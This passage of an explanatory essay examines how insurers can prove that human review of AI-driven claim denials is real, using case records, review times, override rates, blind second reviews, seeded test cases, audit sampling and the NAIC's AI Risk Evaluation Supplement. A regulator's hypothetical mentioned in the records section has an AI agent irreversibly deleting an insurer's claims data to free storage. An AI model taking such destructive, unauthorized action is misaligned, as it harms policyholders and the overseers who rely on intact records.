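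If appeals become easy to write, more people with weak cases will probably appeal too. Suppose such tools raised the appeal rate in the example to 30% among people wrongly denied and 10% among the others. The insurer would receive 1,206 appeals instead of 152. It would pay another 216 people what it owed them, while its reversal rate would fall from 71% to 27%. If each appeal took an hour of staff time at $50, the extra work would cost about $244 for each extra person paid. That is less than the $286 per correction for a second reader in the earlier example, so a surge of appeals would not be just a nuisance to the insurer.

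Official figures do not yet show a general surge in appeals or complaints. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. In the UK, complaints to the ombudsman about car and motorcycle insurance fell from 16,300 in 2023/24 to 13,400 in 2025/26, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Complaints about private medical insurance rose, but AI is only one possible cause. The American data are nearly two years old, and none of these figures show how many appeals or complaints were written with AI.

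A well-written letter can't replace missing evidence. An AI tool could write a persuasive argument that the driver's scratch was new, but she would still need the repairer to look at it. The tool might also invent a fact or misquote the policy, so she should check the letter before sending it. Patients who upload medical records take a further risk, because the main American health privacy law doesn't cover technology companies that aren't health plans or providers.

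Insurers may respond by using AI to read the appeals, which could help sort them and find new evidence. But if the software also rejected appeals, a customer could go through the whole internal process without a person ever considering her loss.

### Appeal, or review before the decision takes effect

Appeals are cheap for the insurer because customers find the mistakes. If the insurer in the example stopped reviewing denials and relied on appeals alone, with the same appeal rates, it would handle 225 appeals and correct 180 wrong denials. At $50 per appeal, each correction would cost $62.50, compared with $187.50 when handlers review every denial.

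But 1,620 people would lose money they were owed, compared with 972 if review came first and appeals followed. Appeals alone would match the review's 720 corrections only if 40% of the people wrongly denied appealed, and little in the American figures suggests that so many would. Those who don't appeal may also be the ones who most need the money, for example because they are ill or find official letters hard to understand.

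The case for human review is strongest when delay could do lasting harm, for example to a patient waiting for an operation. An appeal might be enough for a small deduction from a car claim, if the customer gets a clear letter and can challenge the decision with a short reply.

Even a better reviewer can't fully replace appeals, because customers know things that aren't in the file. An insurer could ask for this information before deciding. It could pay the driver the undisputed £210 at once, tell her why it doubts the claim for the door, and give her a week to reply before a handler settles the rest. This would delay a correct deduction by a few days, but she wouldn't have to get an existing decision overturned. A week is too long for an urgent operation, so the reviewer should telephone the patient's doctor the same day.

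## Records and tests that show whether review was real

Uber's defence in Amsterdam failed for three of the four drivers because the company described its review procedure but couldn't show what its reviewers had done. An insurer that says a person reviews every denial may also have to show a customer, an auditor or a judge what its reviewers did. It needs a record of each review, and tests of whether its reviewers correct mistakes.

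Many insurers may have little of this evidence. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic, a director at AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to American state regulators about how companies govern AI. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), Imsirovic said companies most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Most of them say this in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation.

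### The record of one reviewed case

Suppose a handler reviews the driver's claim before the insurer deducts anything, and pays her the full £390. A good record of that review would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the driver's claim | What it helps to prove | How it can be false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, with its settings on 9 March | Which system gave the advice, so that a tester can run it again | The vendor changes the model but keeps the number |
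| Inputs | Claim form, estimate, five photographs | What the system had to work with | The file contains photographs that never reached the system |
| Output | "Pay £210, door damage older" | What the handler had to accept or reject | Someone replaces the output after a complaint |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Photographs at 10:02, recommendation at 10:09 | That the handler looked at the evidence first | The work queue already marks the claim as a likely denial |
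| Documents opened | Estimate, all five photographs, the policy's damage section | That the handler could have read them | The handler clicks through them without reading |
| Provisional view | "One scrape, pay in full", at 10:08 | Whether the recommendation changed the handler's mind | The handler writes "unsure" on every file |
| Final decision | Pay £390, at 10:21 | The result, and how long it took | A manager changes the result under the handler's login |
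| Reasons | Marks at the same height; repairer found concrete dust and no rust | That the handler used facts about this claim | Software drafts the reasons and the handler signs them |
| Identity and authority | Handler 27, who may change any claim up to £5,000 | That the person could have reversed the recommendation | Handlers share a login, or managers punish anyone who uses the authority |

The software should fill in the version, the times and the list of documents, because a handler who enters them at the end of the week will probably write what the procedure requires rather than what happened. The handler has to supply the provisional view and the reasons.

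Any one of these entries is easy to fake, but it is harder to make them all agree with each other and with records kept elsewhere. If the handler claims to have spoken to the repairer, the insurer's telephone system should show a call between 10:09 and 10:21, and an auditor can ask the repairer about it. If the record shows that someone opened five photographs and a policy within three seconds, the list of documents is little evidence that the person examined them.

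A version number may not identify a system that uses generative AI. Imsirovic pointed out that such a system can include the model's instructions, the information it retrieves, its memory, and the tools it may use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did 59% better on multistep cyberattack tests when given ten times as much computing, with no retraining. A claims model could similarly give different advice after a change to its settings or instructions that left its version number the same, so the record should include those too.

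The insurer should also keep the records where neither handlers nor AI agents can alter them. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, described a hypothetical agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims information to free storage space. A separate copy protects against that. To detect less obvious changes, the insurer can calculate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and store the hashes with an outside company. If a record's hash still matches the stored one, nobody has changed the record since the insurer calculated the hash, though a handler could have entered something false originally.

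### Time per file

Case records are more useful when an inspector compares thousands of them. The easiest thing to compare is how long each review took. The Cigna plaintiffs allege that reviews lasted 1.2 seconds, which would be strong evidence that nobody read the files.

An average review time can hide rushed sign-offs. A handler who completes 32 files in an eight-hour day averages 15 minutes each, even if they sign all 32 in the last minute of the day. Inspectors should look at the time spent on each file, especially the shortest reviews, and at how many decisions a handler signs within the same minute.

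A very short review time can show that a review was not real, but a long one can't show that the review was any good. The handler may have left the file open during lunch, or spent 15 minutes looking for a reason to agree with the model.

### Two teams with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of automated recommendations that reviewers change, is not enough to show that review was real, because reviewers can easily produce a respectable rate without any skill. If they never change a recommendation, though, the customer may suspect a rubber stamp.

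In the earlier example, 1,800 of the 10,800 denials are wrong. The careful team in that example reviews all of them, catches 40% of the wrong denials and mistakenly reverses 2% of the correct ones, for a total of 900 reversals. A careless team that reviews the same files and reverses one in 12 at random also reverses 900.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Denials reversed | 900 | 900 |
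| Override rate | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Wrong denials corrected | 720 | 150 |
| Correct denials reversed by mistake | 180 | 750 |
| Share of reversals that are right | 80% | 17% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 1,080 | 1,650 |
| Share of remaining denials that are wrong | 11% | 17% |

One in six of the denials the careless team overturns was wrong, the same share as among all the files, so the denials it leaves in place are as likely to be wrong as before the review. The team has helped 150 people by luck and paid 750 invalid claims. An insurer that reported only the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

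Imsirovic told regulators that a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a reasonable minimum, since a company with no such example probably has no real review. But examples alone don't prove that review was real, because the careless team could supply 900 of them, including 150 impressive ones.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. Suppose it falls from 8.3% to 4% in a year. The vendor may have improved the model, leaving fewer mistakes to correct, or the handlers may have grown bored. To tell which, the insurer needs to know how many of the overrides were right and how many mistakes the handlers missed.

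### Blind second reviewers

One way to test whether review was real is to have a second reviewer decide some of the same cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first handler's decision. The sample should include both reversed and upheld denials, because a second reviewer who knows that every file is a reversal also knows what the first handler decided.

The insurer could identify the careless team by drawing 50 of each team's reversals at random and having good second reviewers check them. The reviewers should agree with about 40 of the careful team's reversals and only about eight of the careless team's. Samples of upheld denials separate the teams less sharply. In a sample of 300 from each team, about 33 of the careful team's would be wrong, compared with about 50 of the careless team's. The insurer still needs to check upheld denials, because customers lose money in these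 cases.

Simple agreement rates can be very misleading. If two members of the careless team each reverse one denial in 12 at random, they will both uphold a denial 84.0% of the time (11/12 × 11/12) and both reverse it 0.7% of the time (1/12 × 1/12). They therefore agree on nearly 85% of files without reading any.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

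Kappa is about zero for the two careless handlers. If two other handlers had the same override rate but agreed on 95% of files, their kappa would be about 0.67, meaning they achieved roughly two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance.

People who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, so two reviewers can agree on every case and still be wrong. Some of the second reviewers should therefore come from outside the department, and they should have more time than the first handlers did. A third person can settle disagreements, as in a silent trial.

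### Seeded cases

An insurer can test handlers with seeded cases, for which it knows the right answer beforehand and doesn't have to rely on a second reviewer's opinion. It can take an old claim that experts have examined thoroughly, change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation to deny it, and put it in a handler's queue among the real claims. A handler who upholds the denial has missed a known error.

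Suppose the careful team catches 40 of 100 seeded errors. Its true catch rate is probably not exactly 40%, because another 100 cases would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

If a team catches 40 of 100 test cases, its true catch rate is roughly 30% to 50%. The careless team would catch about eight, which puts its rate at roughly 4% to 15%, so the test clearly distinguishes the two teams. Four catches out of ten would be much less informative, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. To halve the margin of error from ten percentage points to five, the insurer would need 400 cases instead of 100.

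The insurer should also seed correct denials, because otherwise a handler who reversed every denial would score 100%. The careful team can be expected to wrongly reverse about two out of 100 correct denials, and the careless team about eight.

Seeded cases can also help estimate how many real errors the model makes. Suppose second reviewers have confirmed that 720 of the careful team's reversals were right. If handlers catch 40% of errors, the model made about 1,800 (720 ÷ 0.4). If the catch rate is between 30% and 50%, the total could be from 1,440 to 2,400.

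This estimate works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An insurer that seeds only obvious errors, such as impossible dates, will get a misleadingly high catch rate and underestimate how many errors remain. It could instead use wrong denials found through appeals and random audits, though the hardest errors may never have been found.

Seeding has practical difficulties too. Someone has to answer the telephone when a handler investigates an invented claim, since a call may settle the case, as the call to the repairer did on the driver's claim. The insurer must also prevent the system from sending a letter or a payment to a customer who doesn't exist. Reviewing 200 seeded cases at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, or $2,500 at the earlier wage of $50 an hour. Preparing them would cost more. But the insurer spends $135,000 a year on reviews, and it seems unwise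 to spend that much without finding out whether they work.

### What a clean audit of payments proves

Audits should cover payments as well as denials, because some payments are too high and others, such as the driver's £210, are partial refusals that the system recorded as approvals.

Suppose an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen payments and finds no errors. If 1% of all payments were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

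For an insurer that makes 89,200 payments a year, a 1% error rate would still mean nearly 900 wrong payments. A clean sample of 300 puts the true error rate below about 1% only if the auditor notices every error. If the auditor would catch only 40% of them, the upper limit is about 2.5%. Even with a perfect auditor, one error in the sample would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 300 payments must be a random sample of all payments. If the claims department picks them, the result mostly reflects which files the department thinks look tidy. An auditor can ask for a numbered list of all payments, draw the sample from it, and check that the list is complete by comparing its length with the number of letters the insurer sent.

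### Who inspects the evidence

An insurer's internal auditors can inspect reviews most easily and most often. They can plant test cases, draw samples and talk to handlers. They should report to the board rather than the head of claims, but they still work for the insurer, and their findings may never be seen outside it.

CMS, the federal Medicare agency, also audits Medicare Advantage plans. Its auditors choose cases from lists of a plan's decisions and go through the files with the plan's staff. Federal rules require a suitable professional to review medical denials, so the auditors can check whether each denial received that review. A signature and a medical licence help show that it did, but it is harder to tell whether the doctor considered that patient's circumstances without a record of which documents the doctor opened.

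Data protection authorities in the EU and the UK can demand records and inspect a company's systems. They want to know whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision was right. A careless team might satisfy them if its members opened every file and appeared free to disagree with the system, but blind second reviews and test cases with known answers would show that the team's decisions depended little on what was in the files.

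Courts can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, to get evidence that insurers never meant outsiders to see. In Minnesota, for example, UnitedHealth must produce documents on evaluation, pay and discipline. A bonus scheme written for managers may show how many files an insurer expected handlers to finish in an hour, even though the review procedure it wrote for regulators will describe careful review.

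Ordinary business records can also show whether handlers had time to review each file. If payroll records show that handlers spent only 900 hours on the 10,800 reviews, instead of the 2,700 hours they need at 15 minutes each, they averaged five minutes per file, whatever the manual required.

Discovery is slow, and the Cigna case may not reach trial before late 2027. Courts limit each side to documents relevant to the dispute and may keep sensitive ones confidential, so the public may learn little from a case that settles. An insurer that already keeps good case records could answer some of the questions without searching through millions of pages.

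### The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

American state regulators have been developing a common set of questions for insurers that use AI. States can use these questions alongside their existing examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the set is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law, and that regulators changed its name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose.

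Version 5.0, which the NAIC's working group discussed on August 31, 2026, has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, how many models directly affect consumers or have a material effect on finances, and an inventory of models |
| B | The insurer's programme for governing AI, including board reporting, testing, staff training, vendors and complaints |
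| C | Details of high-risk models, including their purpose, limits, testing and monitoring, and any action taken against the insurer for using them |
| D | The types of data that models use, such as aerial images or medical records, and where the insurer gets them |

The narrative version of Exhibit B contains the most direct question about human involvement. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer should explain whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles high volumes, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

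The questions about volume and staff may be the most revealing. An insurer can truthfully answer that a person reviews every denial. If it also reports 10,800 denials a year and a review team that has shrunk to one person, who spends 300 hours a year on them, a regulator can calculate that each denial gets 100 seconds on average.

Exhibit C also includes a question about whether a model automates a decision, augments it by suggesting an answer, or supports it by providing information without a suggestion. This distinction could cause some influential tools to be overlooked. An agent that summarises a claim and leaves out the local storm may count as support, so the insurer might not list it among the models with a direct consumer impact, even though an employee could deny the claim because of the summary.

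None of the exhibits includes a specific question about the override rate, the time per file, blind second reviews or seeded cases. Regulators may add their own questions, and these topics would be good additions. They could also look closely at how an insurer classifies its models, because the insurer sets the criteria for which ones are "high-risk" and belong in Exhibit C.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

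Twelve states tested the questions in a pilot that, according to NAIC committee minutes, began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. They were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators had expected ten insurers to take part.

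Before the pilot, the American Council of Life Insurers asked in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) for participation to be voluntary and for regulators not to punish companies over what they found. It also asked regulators to drop Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome, and to make a separate tool for financial examinations. The request to avoid punishment is understandable, because companies will be more candid in a trial if they won't be fined for what they disclose. But a regulator that learned of thousands of wrong denials during a pilot could hardly ignore them.

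The most important dispute for human review was over whether the questionnaire should cover systems that only advise. At a meeting in December 2025, the life insurers' council wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. Regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). If the council had succeeded, an insurer could have left a model out of the questionnaire by having someone sign off on its recommendations, and regulators would not have learned whether that person read them.

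In July 2026 the council asked regulators to also exclude traditional rule-based systems and fixed formulas, because they are transparent and regulators may already review them. That description fits many pricing formulas, but UMR's disputed list of diagnosis codes was also a fixed rule. Version 5.0 keeps a broad definition of an AI system but defines an AI model as something that learns from data, so a list like UMR's might count as a system but not as a model. Most of the detailed questions in Exhibit C are about models.

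Regulators accepted some of the industry's points. They removed legal work and services to insurance agents from the list in Exhibit A, and they may accept an insurer's earlier answers to another state if these are still current. They kept Exhibit D and kept generalized linear models in the supplement, but Exhibit A now counts these models separately so that a regulator can choose not to examine them.

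The American Property Casualty Insurance Association was particularly concerned about confidentiality. Under the supplement, states will keep the answers confidential as far as their laws allow. This probably encourages franker answers, but it also prevents a policyholder from learning what her insurer told the regulator about its reviewers.

The regulators planned two more rounds of public comment and then a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's autumn meeting. The working group had a session there on November 16, 2026, according to NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026). Even after adoption, a state could choose not to use the exhibits.

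Individual states are also acting. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that California's insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI. In early December, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). To learn how well people correct a model's mistakes, a regulator would have to test the handlers as well as the model.

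### Signed certifications

A regulator without the staff to inspect every insurer can ask each one to certify that it follows the rules. Connecticut added an annual certification when it adopted its version of the NAIC's model bulletin in February 2024, according to the law firm Day Pitney (2024). Alabama's new law on prior authorization also requires a yearly certificate.

Signing a certificate takes little effort, and it gives a senior person a reason to ask questions first. The signature alone is weak evidence that the review was real, because the signer may have read only the written procedure. The certificate is stronger evidence if the signer must keep the records behind it. In Connecticut's earlier certificate on insurers' use of data, the insurer or the signer promised to keep supporting records for a commercially reasonable time, according to Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera in *What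 New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*.

An executive could certify that "qualified staff review all denials" without knowing whether the reviews catch errors. A more informative statement, though a less comfortable one to sign, would be "our handlers caught 40 of 100 seeded errors this year, and we estimate that 11% of our final denials were wrong."

### Privacy, and measures that become targets

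A detailed case record also lets the insurer monitor handlers, since it shows when they opened a document, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the model. Handlers have a reasonable interest in not having every pause examined, and most of the useful evidence can be collected without doing that. The insurer doesn't need webcams or keystroke recordings. It can put a staff number in the file and let only a few people match the number to a name. It should also tell handlers that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are.

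Small samples are another reason not to use these measures to punish individuals. If a handler catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. If an insurer cut that handler's bonus because a colleague had caught 25, it might be punishing the handler for bad luck. If software in Europe made such a cut by itself, handlers could bring the same complaint against the insurer that drivers brought against Ola.

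Measures also tend to become less reliable once people are under pressure to meet them, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. If the insurer requires at least ten minutes per file, some handlers will leave the file open while they do something else. If it wants an override rate of 8%, they can reverse every twelfth denial, as the careless team does. If it pays a bonus for catching seeded errors, they will learn to recognise those errors and may take less care with real customers' files.

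A blind second review of randomly chosen files is harder to cheat, because the simplest way for a handler to do well is to make the right decision. But the second reviewers have to be free to say that a colleague was wrong, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. Using several measures together also helps, because a handler who keeps files open without reading them will have good review times but catch few of the seeded errors, and one who reverses everything will catch all the seeded errors but also reverse all the correct seeded denials.

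### What an insurer could publish

Denial and appeal rates, which some American health insurers already report, don't show whether human review works. An insurer could publish a short table each year that does. If the insurer in the running example used the careful team, its table might look like this:

| Figure for the year | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 100,000 |
| Claims paid in full without a person | 89,200 |
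| Possible denials, and how many a person reviewed | 10,800, all reviewed |
| Middle review time, and share of reviews under two minutes | 14 minutes, 3% |
| Denials that reviewers reversed | 900 |
| Reversals that blind second reviewers judged right | 80 of a random 100 |
| Final denials that blind second reviewers judged wrong | 65 of a random 600 |
| Seeded errors that reviewers caught | 40 of 100 |
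| Correct seeded denials that reviewers reversed by mistake | 2 of 100 |
| Appeals, and how many succeeded | 152, of which 108 succeeded |

The line on final denials matters most to policyholders. If 65 of 600 are wrong, the true share of wrong denials is probably between about 9% and 14%, so between 850 and 1,350 people didn't get money they were owed. Re-examining the 600 denials at 15 minutes each would cost $7,500. The insurer should pay the 65 people it found and look for patterns that would help it find the others.

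A sensible insurer might hesitate to publish this table. Newspapers would report that it wrongly denies about 1,000 claims a year, and lawyers could use the figures against it, while a worse competitor that had never measured its errors could say that a trained professional reviews every denial. This is a strong reason for supervisors to require the same figures from every insurer, using the same definitions, with an outside auditor checking the samples. Even then, an insurer with many complicated claims could look worse than one with simple claims and less careful handlers, so it would be fairer to compare similar types of claim.

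The driver still could not learn from the table what happened to her own claim. The insurer could send her the main parts of her case record with its decision, using the handler's staff number instead of a name. If the record showed that the handler had opened only one of her five photographs, she would know what to ask about.
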